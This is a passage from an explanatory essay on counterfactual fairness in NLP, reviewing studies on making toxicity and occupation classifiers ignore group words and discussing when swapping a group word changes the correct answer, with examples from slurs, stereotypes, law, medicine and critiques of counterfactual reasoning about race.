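The problem starts in the training data. Dixon and colleagues trained their toxicity model on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages, where "gay" was six times as common in toxic comments as in comments overall. "Queer" was five times as common and "homosexual" four times, while "heterosexual" was slightly rarer in toxic comments than elsewhere. About 10% of all the comments were toxic, so something like 58% of those containing "gay" were toxic. The word therefore helped the model predict the labels, and the model had too few harmless comments containing it to learn when the word didn't indicate toxicity.

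Dixon and colleagues left the group words visible to the model and added 4,620 non-toxic passages from Wikipedia articles to the training data. They added enough for each affected word to bring its share of toxic examples down to the average. They did this separately for short and long comments because toxic comments tend to be shorter.

The test used toxic and harmless sentence templates filled with group words, such as "I hate all" followed by a group. Summed across groups, the gap in false positive rates was 29% smaller than for the original model, and the gap in false negative rates was 16% smaller. Adding the same number of randomly chosen passages did not reduce either gap. The model's general performance hardly changed, with its AUC, the probability that a random toxic comment scores higher than a random harmless one, going from 0.960 to 0.959.

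This model could still use the word "gay" as evidence, but its training encouraged this less. Other researchers tried to stop models from using such words at all.

### Three ways to make a model ignore group words

Garg and colleagues compared three methods. Blinding replaces every group word on a list with the same placeholder, so the model can tell that a comment mentions a group but not which one. Augmentation adds copies of the training comments with different group words and gives each copy the original's label. Counterfactual logit pairing penalises the model during training for scoring a comment and its swapped version differently. The model then learns to minimise

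Σ J(f(x), y) + λ Σ E|g(x) − g(x′)|.

Here J is the ordinary loss for a wrong prediction and x′ is a randomly chosen swapped version of the comment x. The logit g(x) is the model's score on a log-odds scale, so a probability p has a logit of ln(p/(1 − p)). The developer chooses λ, the strength of the penalty.

For example, the original model's scores of 0.98 for "Some people are gay" and 0.02 for "Some people are straight" have logits of 3.9 and −3.9, a difference of 7.8. The ordinary loss for scoring a harmless sentence at 0.98 is 3.9. With λ = 0.05, the pairing penalty adds about 0.4, a tenth of the ordinary loss. With λ = 5, it adds 39, ten times the ordinary loss, so giving the two sentences the same score reduces the total loss far more than classifying either one correctly.

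Garg and colleagues trained small neural networks on 160,000 Wikipedia comments. They used 35 of their 50 group terms in training and kept most of the rest to test whether the methods worked on new words. They measured the gaps on private comments from another forum, where people mentioned groups more often. The swap gap in the table is the average change in a comment's score when its group word changes, for comments of up to ten words. The error-rate gaps are averages over all pairs of group words. Each figure is the mean of ten training runs.

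| Training method | Swap gap, harmless comments | Swap gap, toxic comments | False positive gap | True positive gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.140 | 0.241 | 0.084 | 0.082 |
| Blinding | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.039 | 0.114 |
| Augmentation | 0.127 | 0.155 | 0.065 | 0.083 |
| Pairing, λ = 0.05 | 0.071 | 0.165 | 0.058 | 0.078 |
| Pairing, λ = 1 | 0.007 | 0.010 | 0.039 | 0.104 |
| Pairing, λ = 5 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.041 | 0.112 |

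Blinding and strong pairing almost eliminated the swap gap and halved the false positive gap, but widened the true positive gap by more than a third. Whether this counts as progress towards equalised odds depends on how one combines the last two gaps. With λ = 5, their sum fell from 0.166 to 0.153, but the larger of the two rose from 0.084 to 0.112. Equal opportunity improves if the favourable outcome is having a harmless comment left online, and gets worse if it is having abuse removed.

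Weak pairing narrowed both error-rate gaps, but the true positive gap shrank by only 0.004, and the paper does not report how much results varied between runs. Augmentation narrowed the false positive gap but not the true positive gap, although the paper's text says both improved.

All the models had an AUC between 0.962 and 0.964 on the Wikipedia test comments, so this overall measure did not show that the errors had shifted between groups.

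A model can also give two sentences the same wrong score. After blinding, the model scored both "Some people are gay" and "Some people are straight" at 0.61. With a threshold of 0.5, it would flag both harmless sentences, whereas the original model flagged only the one about gay people. The placeholder had acquired a toxic association from the words it replaced. Strong pairing avoided this problem and scored both sentences at 0.14.

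Blinding did not help with words missing from the list. "Christian" was one of the words kept out of training, and the blinded model scored "Some people are Christian" at 0.16. Changing "Christian" to "Muslim" raised the score by 0.45, compared with 0.42 in the original model. Across all the words kept out of training, the swap gap on harmless comments was 0.091 with ordinary training, 0.090 with blinding and 0.076 with the strongest pairing.

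### Why the models missed more abuse

Garg and colleagues looked at toxic comments that the strongest pairing model and the original model classified differently. The pairing model missed 83 that the original had caught, and caught 20 that the original had missed. One of the researchers judged that 27 of the 83 and none of the 20 had asymmetric swaps, meaning that changing the group word would change the right answer.

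A model that ignores group words can't avoid some mistakes on asymmetric swaps, as the previous section explained, but such swaps account for only a third of the new misses. The other 56 still outnumber the 20 gains.

Another likely cause is that the original model's suspicion of certain group words also helped it catch real abuse. Take the example filter from the first section, which flags 180 of 200 toxic comments mentioning "gay" and 160 of 800 harmless ones. Suppose that 30 of the toxic comments and 144 of the harmless ones exceed the threshold only because the word "gay" raises their score. If the filter stops reacting to the word, the rates become:

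| Filter | "gay": true positive rate, false positive rate | "straight": true positive rate, false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Reacts to "gay" | 0.90, 0.20 | 0.90, 0.02 |
| Ignores the word | 0.75, 0.02 | 0.90, 0.02 |

A true positive gap of 0.15 replaces the false positive gap. The filter makes far fewer mistakes in total on the "gay" comments (66 instead of 180), but it now protects gay people less well than straight people. To close the new gap, the developer would need a model that recognises the 30 toxic comments from the rest of their wording.

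There is some evidence of this link between false alarms and detection in a much larger model. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024) tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on hate speech and on counterspeech, which quotes hateful language to oppose it. The model generally caught more hate speech about the groups whose counterspeech it wrongly flagged more often. There were exceptions. For example, the model caught similar shares of hate speech about Jewish people (96%) and disabled people (98%), but wrongly flagged more counterspeech about Jewish people.

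Garg and colleagues expected asymmetric swaps to be rarer among harmless comments, so they also tried applying the pairing penalty only to those. But the penalty still affected toxic comments. With λ = 1, the swap gap on toxic comments fell from 0.241 to 0.029, so the model was treating group words alike there too.

This happens because the network represents each word by a single vector, a list of numbers that it uses in every comment. After ordinary training, the average similarity between the vectors of two group words was 0.25, where 1 means the same direction. With λ = 5, it was 0.87 when the penalty covered all comments and 0.81 when the penalty covered only harmless ones. Once "gay" and "straight" have nearly the same vector, the network can hardly tell them apart in any comment. Newer language models adjust a word's representation to the surrounding text, so selective pairing might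 work better in them, but this experiment did not test that.

### Robustness to synonyms

Pruksachatkun and colleagues borrowed certified robustness from a different field. This technique guarantees that a prediction will not change when someone replaces words in a text with others from a permitted set. For a small neural network, they used interval bound propagation, which calculates an upper limit on the model's loss across all permitted replacements. Training then reduces this limit together with the ordinary loss. For BERT, a language model from 2018, they used SAFER, which randomly replaces words before the model processes the text.

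The permitted replacements were mostly near-synonyms. "Girl" could become "girls" or "women", but not "boy". The researchers therefore also tested a version with added gender swaps, such as "he" for "she".

The table shows results for two datasets, with the AUC in brackets. For toxic comments from Jigsaw, each figure is the sum of the gaps in true and false positive rates across groups defined by gender and sexual orientation. For biographies, where the model guesses a person's occupation, each figure is the sum of the gaps in true positive rates between men and women.

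| Data and model | Ordinary training | Synonym robustness | Synonyms and gender swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments, small network | 0.508 (0.957) | 0.184 (0.913) | 0.237 (0.947) |
| Comments, BERT | 0.553 (0.914) | 0.286 (0.918) | 0.347 (0.968) |
| Biographies, small network | 0.131 (0.787) | 0.127 (0.743) | 0.104 (0.749) |
| Biographies, BERT | 0.148 (0.796) | 0.134 (0.744) | 0.097 (0.761) |

On the small network, synonym robustness reduced the gap on comments far more than the other remedies tested. Adversarial training left a gap of 0.491, and giving some training examples more weight left a gap of 0.505.

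This is weak evidence that ignoring group words equalises error rates, because the synonym version involved no explicit gender swaps. The small network may also have started flagging fewer comments overall. Its summed false positive gap fell from 0.197 to 0.005, which could happen if it produced almost no false positives for any group. The tables show the gaps but not the underlying error rates, so this explanation remains possible. Adding gender swaps raised the false positive gap to 0.062 and left the true positive gap almost unchanged (0.175, compared with 0.179). AUC also recovered, which would be consistent with the filter flagging more comments again.

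Pruksachatkun and colleagues also looked at 488 comments that the ordinary network wrongly flagged and the robust one did not. For each comment, they estimated which five words most influenced each network. Gender words appeared less often for the robust network (23 times) than for the ordinary one (37 times), but even 37 is only about 1.5% of the 2,440 words selected, so gender words can explain little of the improvement. The count did not include words for sexual orientation.

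Adding gender swaps helped on biographies but widened the gap in error rates on comments. The researchers suggest this is because they swapped only male and female words, while the comments also mentioned transgender, non-binary, gay, lesbian and bisexual people. Treating "he" and "she" alike does nothing for a comment that mentions "lesbian". In the biographies, the swaps matched the two groups being compared. This explains why the swaps didn't help on comments, but not why the gap grew. A change in how readily the filter flags comments may be the reason. The tasks also differ, in that changing "she" to "he" does not change whether a person is a surgeon, but it can change whether a comment is abusive.

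Removing gender from the model's word vectors also had mixed effects. It reduced the gap on biographies from 0.131 to 0.106 but slightly increased the gap on comments, from 0.508 to 0.525. *Debiasing Embeddings for Reduced Gender Bias in Text Classification* (Prost, Thain and Bolukbasi, 2019) had already reported that the standard technique can make an occupation classifier more biased, because it gives the classifier a less noisy signal of gender. The paper also found that a fairly small adjustment to the technique could reduce the bias while keeping the classifier accurate.

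### Two measures of the same gender gap

In *Addressing Both Statistical and Causal Gender Fairness in NLP Models*, Chen, Ji and Evans (2024) directly measured the difference between equal error rates and equal answers. They used almost 400,000 online biographies to calculate two gaps for each of 28 occupations.

For nurses, the statistical gap is the true positive rate for biographies of women minus the rate for biographies of men, as in equal opportunity. To get the causal gap, the researchers made a female and a male version of every nurse's biography by changing pronouns and titles such as "Mr". They then subtracted the true positive rate for the male versions from the rate for the female versions. Both versions describe the same career, whereas the statistical gap compares biographies of real women and men, whose careers may differ.

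A simple word-count model shows the most that ignoring group words can achieve. Chen and colleagues set the weights of all the listed gender words in this model to zero. The causal gap was then exactly zero for every occupation, but most occupations still had a statistical gap. Men and women in the same job write about different things, and the model still used those differences.

The gap in error rates and the gap between swapped versions can even have opposite signs. With its original weights, this model recognised female pastors 1.3 percentage points more often than male ones, but it recognised the female versions of pastors' biographies 8.8 points less often than the male versions. A developer would therefore conclude that the model slightly favoured women or that it was biased against them, depending on which gap they measured.

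Chen and colleagues then trained BERT with several remedies, including augmentation with gender-swapped copies and reweighting. Reweighting gives each biography a weight based on how common its combination of occupation and gender is, without changing any words. The table shows the typical size of each gap across occupations (the root mean square), in percentage points.

| Training method | Statistical gap | Causal gap | Accuracy |
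|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 7.5 | 1.5 | 95.64% |
| Swapped copies | 6.5 | 0.1 | 95.65% |
| Reweighting | 4.6 | 0.4 | 95.51% |
| Swapped copies and reweighting | 4.6 | 0.1 | 95.78% |

Training on swapped copies removed about 90% of the causal gap but only 13% of the statistical gap, a reduction no larger than the variation between training runs. Reweighting to balance the data cut the statistical gap by 38% and the causal gap by three-quarters, so it did more to make predictions invariant to swaps than swapping did to equalise error rates. Combining the two methods gave the best overall result, but more than 60% of the statistical gap remained.

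On toxic comments about women and men, the remedies worked against each other:

| Training method | Statistical gap, toxic comments | Causal gap, toxic comments | Statistical gap, harmless comments | Causal gap, harmless comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2.8 | 2.3 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| Swapped copies | 2.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| Reweighting | 2.1 | 4.9 | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| Swapped copies and reweighting | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

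The figures are the sizes of the gaps in percentage points, regardless of which gender they favour. Reweighting reduced the statistical gaps but doubled the causal gap on toxic comments. Only the combination reduced all four gaps. These results are less reliable than those for biographies, because the test set contained only about 600 toxic comments and the gaps were small to begin with.

Chen and colleagues reviewed earlier work and found only one study, by Garg and colleagues, that had evaluated language models with both kinds of measure. Many researchers had trained models on swapped copies and then checked only whether swaps still changed the answers.

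### Rewriting more than one word

Swapping one word often produces an unnatural sentence, so Lohia (2022), in *Counterfactual Multi-Token Fairness in Text Classification*, changes several words together, for example turning "She is going to church" into "He is going to temple". Lohia adds the rewritten texts to the training data with the original labels, and measures success by the flip rate, the share of texts for which at least one rewritten version gets a different prediction.

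The flip rate does not measure errors, which matters for Lohia's method because the method sometimes replaces other influential words with their opposites, such as "polite" with "rude", and keeps the original label. A model trained this way could learn to ignore words that matter for the task.

Qian, Ross and colleagues (2022) describe the largest project of this kind, a dataset called PANDA, in *Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP*. They paid 524 people to produce 98,583 rewritten passages, each changing a person's gender, race or age and everything that depended on it. In a passage about Queen Victoria, "Queen" became "King", "Victoria" became "Victor" and "her mother" became "his mother". Qian and colleagues then trained a model on these examples to rewrite text automatically.

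They first used it to rewrite the general text used to train RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, and called the resulting model FairBERTa. They also rewrote the examples used to train models for particular tasks, such as recognising paraphrases and judging sentiment. Their "fairscore" is the percentage of predictions that change when the test text is rewritten. Across five tasks, it averaged 4.66% for ordinary RoBERTa, 3.23% after training on rewritten task examples, and 3.19% with rewriting at both stages. Accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point on average. But on the task with the least training data, rewriting the task examples worsened RoBERTa's fairscore from 4.03% to 6.45%.

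These results show that rewriting can make predictions more stable with little loss in performance on tasks where a person's group seldom matters. They leave open whether error rates became more equal, because neither the fairscore nor the paper's other fairness tests compare error rates between groups.

Chen and colleagues tested Zari, a version of the language model ALBERT whose general training included gender-swapped text. After ordinary training on the biographies, Zari's statistical gap was 8.4 points, compared with 7.9 for standard ALBERT, and its causal gap was 2.8 points, compared with 2.6. The swapped text had therefore brought no lasting benefit on either measure.

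Qian and colleagues advise caution in using their method for hate speech because some definitions cover only attacks on minoritised groups. A comment that counts as hateful about women may therefore not count as hateful about men. They also cite *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias* (2022), which found that models trained on edited copies wrongly flagged more harmless text in tests on hate speech and sexism. The edits in that study differed from PANDA's, but the result shows that adding edited copies can increase the errors that group swaps are meant to reduce.

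### A test on Dutch hate speech

Training on swapped copies appears to have worked in a more recent experiment. In *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection*, Bauer, Kaushal and colleagues (2025) took a Dutch version of BERT that already detected hate speech and trained it further on swapped copies of social media posts. They compared four ways of choosing the replacement words.

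One method kept a swap only if a language model gave the new sentence at least as high a probability as the original. In "all Moroccans should go back to their country", for example, this is meant to favour replacing "Moroccans" with "Turks" over "Germans", because Turkish people in the Netherlands face similar abuse. The method was also meant to filter out unnatural sentences, but it let through grammatical errors and odd phrases.

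The researchers tested each model on 34 short templates, such as "hug" or "destroy" followed by a group word. They filled every template with each of 85 words.

| How the researchers chose the swaps | Equalised odds gap | Swap gap, harmless templates | Swap gap, toxic templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| No swapped copies | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.11 |
| Kept swaps at least as likely as the original | 0.11 | 0.001 | 0.20 |
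| Swapped words within the same category | 0.36 | 0.003 | 0.28 |
| Let a language model choose freely | 0.18 | 0.011 | 0.26 |
| Let a language model choose from a list | 0.25 | 0.001 | 0.32 |

All four methods reduced the equalised odds gap and almost eliminated the swap gap on harmless templates, but they made answers less stable on toxic templates. Bauer and colleagues found this counterintuitive and suggested that unrealistic copies, such as a sentence about "coming out as old", may have added noise.

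The models' results on real posts suggest another explanation. Before the extra training, the model caught 91% of offensive posts, and 63% of the posts it labelled offensive were. Afterwards, the models caught 80% or 81%, and 76% to 79% of the posts they labelled offensive were. They were therefore labelling fewer posts offensive. Such a model might clear nearly every harmless template, whatever the group word, but score more of the toxic templates close to its threshold, where a small effect of the group word is enough to change the label.

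The fall in the equalised odds gap is also less impressive than it looks. The researchers calculated the gap across seven broad categories, such as religion, age and nationality, so it could be small even if the model treated "Muslim" and "Christian" very differently. The templates also make equal error rates easier to achieve than real comments would, because every group word appears in exactly the same sentences. A model that ignored the group words would therefore have equal error rates.

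This difference between templates and real text probably explains much of the disagreement between studies. Swapped copies greatly reduced the equalised odds gap on Dutch templates, but barely changed the true positive gap on real forum comments or the statistical gap on real biographies. The celebrity photographs in the previous section fit the same pattern.

### Measurements in large language models

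Recent studies of large language models usually measure either error rates or the effects of swapping group words. In *Are Stereotypes Leading LLMs' Zero-Shot Stance Detection?*, Dubreuil, Gourru and colleagues (2025) measured equal opportunity in five models, including GPT-3.5 and Meta's Llama 3 8B. The models had to decide whether a post supported or opposed a politician or a policy. The researchers compared posts in African American English with posts in Standard American English, and simple texts with complex ones. They balanced the samples so each group contained the same number of supportive and opposing posts.

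They found only small differences between the dialects, though some models linked African American English with opposition to Donald Trump. They also found that models wrongly linked simple writing with support for marijuana. Swapping group words could not detect either pattern, because it leaves the dialect and style of a text unchanged. The dialect labels came from another classifier, so they are approximate.

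In *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction*, Amiri-Margavi, Gholami Davodi and colleagues (2026) measured only how responses changed when group words were swapped. They asked GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B for career advice with 30 prompts, changing the user's stated age, gender and nationality to make eight versions of each. Neither model refused, but GPT-4 used more hedging words, such as "might" and "could", with younger men, and Llama's tone varied more widely between groups. Career advice has no single correct answer, so the study could not calculate error rates. More hedging might make the advice less useful, or it might be appropriate caution.

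*Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor* (2026) swapped the identities of the person telling a joke and the person hearing it, but kept the joke the same. The swaps consistently affected whether proprietary models refused to write a joke, what intentions they attributed to the speaker and how much social impact they predicted. These results also measure changes in the models' answers rather than errors.

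The hate speech tests by Wang and Song in the first section come closer to measuring both things, because some of their sentences were worded identically for every group. But Wang and Song, like the researchers who audited career advice and jokes, tested existing models and did not train any to ignore group words. A developer can also prompt a large model to ignore groups, but that doesn't change its training. So the clearest measurements of how such training affects error rates in English text still come from two small networks, BERT and ALBERT.

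## When does changing the group word change the right answer?

Changing the group word in a sentence nearly always changes what the sentence means. "She is a good singer" and "He is a good singer" describe different people, and one can be true while the other is false. The correct answer to a particular question about the sentence may still stay the same. Both sentences express praise, so a sentiment classifier should label both positive. But a translator working into French has to change "chanteuse" to "chanteur".

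A swap is therefore meaning-preserving or asymmetric only in relation to a task. Let y_T(x) be the correct answer to task T for the text x. The swap from x to x′ is meaning-preserving for that task if

y_T(x) = y_T(x′),

and asymmetric if the two answers differ. One swap can leave the answer to one question alone and change the answer to another:

| Swap | Question with the same answer | Question with a different answer |
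|---|---|---|
| "She is a good singer" / "He is a good singer" | Is the sentence positive? | What is the French translation? |
| "My son turned 18 in May 2024" / "My daughter turned 18 in May 2024" | In what year was the child born? | Did US law require the child to register for a possible military draft? |
| "The man's haemoglobin is 125 g/L" / "The woman's haemoglobin is 125 g/L" | What did the laboratory measure? | Is the patient anaemic? |
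| "Muslims are terrorists" / "Methodists are terrorists" | Is the statement true? | Does it repeat a common stereotype? |

Whether changing the group word changes the right answer also depends on how finely the task divides the possible answers. "I hate gay people" and "I hate straight people" are both toxic if the only labels are "toxic" and "harmless". But suppose the task is to score severity, and the right scores are 0.95 and 0.80. A strict swap test might require the model's two scores to be within 0.05 of each other, in which case at least one must be wrong by 0.05 or more.

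### Words with a second sense

The insult in "That's so gay" depends on a second sense of "gay", roughly "stupid" or "bad", which "straight" lacks. A pupil who says it about homework is using the name of a group as a term of contempt, even though they aren't discussing anyone's sexuality. "Some people are gay" uses the ordinary sense, so replacing "gay" with "straight" is safe there. A list of word pairs therefore can't show which swaps preserve meaning, because the same pair can be safe in one sentence and not in another.

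The second sense doesn't have to be insulting. In "Give me a straight answer", "straight" has nothing to do with sexuality, and replacing it with "gay" makes the request nonsensical or mocking. Automatic swaps cause similar problems with "white wine" and "a white lie".

Some phrases get their meaning from the people who made them famous. In 1966, activists in the United States made "Black Power" a slogan for the self-determination of Black Americans. Neo-Nazis and other white supremacists took up "white power" in opposition to it. Someone who knew only the individual words could not work out this difference. Context still matters, since a historian who quotes "white power" is not endorsing it.

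### Slurs and who uses them

Slurs denigrate people purely for belonging to a group, as Stojnić and Lepore (2025) explain in *The Evolving Understanding of Slurs*. A slur and a neutral name can refer to the same people, so replacing "gay people" with a slur for gay people turns a description into an attack without changing the group. Replacing one slur with another can also change the severity. "Limey", for a British person, is far milder than the worst racial slurs.

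A slur can derogate people even if it offends nobody. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Pejorative Language* distinguishes slurring people from insulting them, which means causing them to feel offended. For example, a racist slur at a Ku Klux Klan rally derogates Black people although none are there to hear it.

The correct label depends on what the task is meant to detect. In the data that Garg and colleagues used, a toxic comment is a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make people leave a discussion. A slur on a racist forum might not drive anyone away, so it might not count as toxic under this definition. If the task is instead to find comments that derogate a group, the slur counts wherever it appears.

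The right answer can depend on the speaker when a sentence uses a slur that the targeted group has reclaimed. Many readers would accept "As a gay man, I love you queers" but find "As a straight man, I love you queers" offensive, even though "queers" refers to the same people in both.

A reclaimed slur may have gained a second, friendly meaning, but there must also be a social rule about who may use it that way. Without such a rule, anyone could use the friendly sense, just as anyone can use either sense of "bank", but outsiders usually cannot. Groups sometimes make exceptions for close friends. If a post doesn't mention its author's identity, the right answer may depend on information that isn't in the text, so no group swap can test whether a filter handles it correctly.

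### Stereotypes about one group

Angelina Wang, a computer scientist at Cornell University, criticises a well-known set of test sentences in *Identities are not Interchangeable* (Wang, 2025). The test set's creators collected 16 stereotypes, including "Women should not be in the STEM fields" and "Asians are bad at driving", and combined each one with every group on their list. One result was "Asians should not be in the STEM fields", which is not a real stereotype and may even contradict one.

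Wang's criticism is sound if the task is to recognise stereotypes. But the swap is probably harmless for a toxicity filter, because both versions would exclude people from science for belonging to a group.

Whether a compliment is offensive can also depend on the group. Calling a Black person "articulate" can be a microaggression, a subtle form of discrimination, because it may imply surprise. Wang notes that people are unlikely to hear it that way when it describes someone from a different marginalised group. Similarly, "good at math" repeats a stereotype about Asian people but not about women.

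Sarah-Jane Leslie's *The original sin of cognition* (2017) examines why some generalisations about groups spread so easily. It concerns "generics", statements such as "mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus" that give no number or proportion. People accept this one although very few mosquitoes carry the virus. Leslie argues that they accept it because the property is dangerous, and that some prejudices work in the same way. People also generalise like this more readily about a group if they think its members share an underlying nature.

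This helps explain the last row of the table. "Muslims are terrorists" and "Methodists are terrorists" are equally false, and a fact-checker should reject both. But if readers already see Muslims as all alike, a few violent cases may be enough to make some of them accept the first statement, while the second would mostly puzzle them.

Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, built test questions on the principle that an assumption does more harm when it matches a stereotype. In one, a man with a new briefcase and a man in a wheelchair enter a lawyer's office, and someone asks who couldn't understand the discussion. The researchers count it as more harmful to assume it was the man in the wheelchair. They also consider it worse to assume that a Muslim person is a terrorist than that an atheist is.

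They defend ranking harms this way because moderators seldom simply choose between removing a comment and leaving it. More often, moderators decide how urgently to deal with a comment and how much human attention it needs. Someone could reply that a false accusation of terrorism wrongs an atheist just as much. That disagreement is about values, and it affects which comment to review first, but not a yes-or-no label if both comments are clearly toxic.

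### Laws and medical facts

US law generally prohibits discrimination by race, religion or sex, but it has many exceptions. Wang, Phan and colleagues wrote legal questions based on the law at the end of 2024. At that time, the military draft applied to men but not women, so changing "son" to "daughter" in a question about the draft changed the right answer.

Another question concerns a clothing shop that bans all headwear at work. The shop can refuse to let an applicant wear a baseball cap, but it cannot treat a hijab the same way, because Title VII of the Civil Rights Act requires employers to reasonably accommodate religious practice. A further question concerns a synagogue hiring an executive director to plan its policies. The synagogue may restrict its search to Reform Jews, although most employers are not allowed to consider religion at all.

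Changing a person's age can also change the right answer. Wang points out that the main US law against age discrimination in employment protects only workers aged 40 and over. So "They rejected me because I'm 50" may describe a violation of that law, but "They rejected me because I'm 30" does not. A model asked whether the speaker is complaining should still answer yes to both, because both sentences describe the same kind of treatment.

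Legal answers also depend on place and time. Wang, Phan and colleagues ask whether Catholics or Protestants had the better case for asylum in the United States in 2014 based on persecution in Mexico, and the answer might be different for another country or year.

In medicine, changing the group word sometimes changes the right answer because the groups differ physically. The World Health Organization's threshold for anaemia is a haemoglobin level of 130 grams per litre for men and 120 for women who are not pregnant. A result of 125 therefore indicates anaemia in a man but not in a woman.

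Race is more contentious. Until 2021, a widely used equation for kidney function multiplied the result by 1.159 if the patient was Black. If a white patient's estimate was 55, below the common threshold of 60 for kidney disease, a Black patient of the same age and sex with the same blood test result would get 64. Critics argued that this delayed care for Black patients, and a revised equation dropped race but kept sex, so changing "white" to "Black" no longer changes the answer.

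Wang, Phan and colleagues cite research in which medical models that ignored race were worse at correcting racial disparities than models that used it, so the kidney equation does not show that medicine should always ignore race.

### Roles, customs and open questions

History and culture can also make a group word relevant. Wang, Phan and colleagues mention two failures by Google's Gemini, which produced pictures of racially diverse Nazis and recommended the British actor Benedict Cumberbatch to play the last emperor of China.

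Here, too, the right answer depends on the task. A picture for a history textbook should show what German soldiers of the 1940s looked like. A theatre director has more freedom, as in the musical *Hamilton*, where Black and Latino actors were deliberately chosen to play the founders of the United States. If a user asks for "a soldier" without naming a country or period, there may be no reason to prefer any race.

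Customs leave more room for disagreement. In one question, the researchers ask whether a white American or a member of the Lakota tribe should avoid wearing a war bonnet, a feathered headdress with cultural significance, to a costume party. Their answer is the white American. Someone who thinks anyone may wear any costume would reject this answer, whereas the anaemia threshold doesn't depend on the reader's opinion of cultural appropriation.

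Wang, Phan and colleagues therefore separate descriptive questions, which have a reasonably objective answer, from normative questions, which depend on values that the questioner should state. They call a third type correlation tasks. For example, a model might have to complete "The woman worked as" and "The man worked as". The prompt doesn't specify whether the answers should reflect the jobs people actually have or a world without occupational stereotypes. Until someone specifies this, there are no correct answers to compare, so the swap is neither meaning-preserving nor asymmetric.

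Sometimes the best response is to leave the choice to the user. The Turkish sentence "o bir doktor" can mean "she is a doctor" or "he is a doctor", so a translation program can offer both translations.

### When changing one word is not enough

"Christians go to church" is true as a generalisation, but "Jews go to church" is not. Garg and colleagues note that the closer counterpart is "Jews go to temple", which changes two words. This hardly matters for a toxicity filter, because all three sentences are harmless. For a fact-checker, only the one-word swap changes the right answer.

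It can be hard to know how many other words to change to keep the sentence natural. To rewrite "Christians go to church on Sunday and celebrate Easter" for Jews, a researcher might change Sunday to Saturday and Easter to Passover. But the two festivals commemorate different events, so Passover is not a Jewish version of Easter. Each extra change makes it less certain that a difference in the model's output comes from the group itself, but if the researcher changes too few words, the model may be reacting to an odd sentence.

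### Can a person's race change while everything else stays the same?

The same difficulty arises when researchers imagine changing a person instead of a sentence. In *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, Kohler-Hausmann (2019) objects to the common idea that discrimination means treating someone worse than an otherwise identical person of another race. She starts from the view that race is socially constructed, meaning that history and institutions, not biology, created racial categories and gave them their significance.

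In a 1984 television sketch, the comedian Eddie Murphy wore make-up to pass as a white man in New York. A shopkeeper gave him a free newspaper and a bank lent him $50,000 without collateral. The make-up changed how people saw Murphy, but Kohler-Hausmann argues that it makes no sense to imagine a white Eddie Murphy who is otherwise the same person. Being Black in the United States shaped his education, his humour, his speech and how other people treated him. Changing his race while keeping all of these the same would be like turning Germany into Uruguay without changing its history, language or institutions.

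Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, develop the objection by distinguishing causes from constituents. A rock can cause a window to break, and the rock and the window exist independently. Hydrogen and oxygen are constituents of water, not causes of it. They argue that many supposed effects of sex or race are constituents of the social category.

They illustrate this with religion. Suppose a model treats being Catholic as a cause and attending Sunday Mass as one of its effects. It should then be possible to have all Catholics attend Saturday synagogue services instead of Mass and leave Catholicism otherwise unchanged. But Mass is part of what makes Catholicism the religion it is, so replacing it would change the category itself.

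Hu and Kohler-Hausmann apply the same reasoning to a study of graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in the 1970s. The university admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants. The gap disappeared within departments, because women applied more often to departments that were harder to get into. Researchers who want to isolate the effect of sex usually compare men and women who applied to the same department. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann respond that the association between men and mathematics is part of what sex means in society. Comparing applicants within the mathematics department doesn't remove that association, and the comparison alone can't determine whether the university's practices were fair.

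The objection is strongest for questions about whole societies. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that individual Catholics can skip Mass, and that an experimenter can describe such a person to an employer and see how the employer responds. The comparison may therefore still be useful for a decision about one applicant, even if nobody can say what Catholicism without Mass would be.

### Does editing words avoid the problem?

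Garg and colleagues reply that they change words, not people. This answers the objection as it applies to measurement, because anyone can run a model on both versions of a text and attribute any change in the score to the changed word.

But the reply doesn't show that both versions should get the same score, because a group word can affect how a reader should understand the rest of the text. *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2024) describes a thought experiment in which people watch a woman move a stick and speak. Viewers who think she is a witch see her casting a spell with a wand, while others see a woman talking to herself and waving a branch.

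Real readers make similar inferences. According to studies that Hu and Kohler-Hausmann cite, people form beliefs about someone's social class and criminal record from a typically Black name. In another study, people were more likely to see a push as violent if they thought the person pushing was Black.

The researchers apply this to a prosecutor who reads two files that are identical except for the suspect's race. Neither suspect has been arrested before. If the prosecutor believes that police arrest Black people more readily, the Black suspect's clean record may seem more remarkable.

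A calculation shows how the same record can be different evidence. Suppose that half the people in each of two groups are law-abiding and half are not, but police patrol one group's neighbourhoods much more heavily. The chances of having no arrests are:

| Group | Law-abiding people | Other people | Law-abiding share of those with no arrests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightly policed | 90% | 50% | 64% |
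| Heavily policed | 60% | 10% | 86% |

The figures are invented, but they show that "no previous arrests" can be much stronger evidence of good conduct in the heavily policed group. A model that predicted conduct accurately would give the two files different scores. Whether a prosecutor may act on that difference is a legal and moral question. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that anyone testing for discrimination has to decide which similarities entitle two people to equal treatment, and cannot use statistical methods to make that decision.

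Word swaps can still be useful. In a 2004 experiment, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers fictional résumés with randomly assigned names. Résumés with typically white names received 50% more callbacks than those with typically Black names. Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, argues that such experiments change a signal of race instead of race itself. The names act as signals because employers associate them with race, which is compatible with race being socially constructed. Weinberger adds that what counts as a signal of race depends partly on social facts and values.

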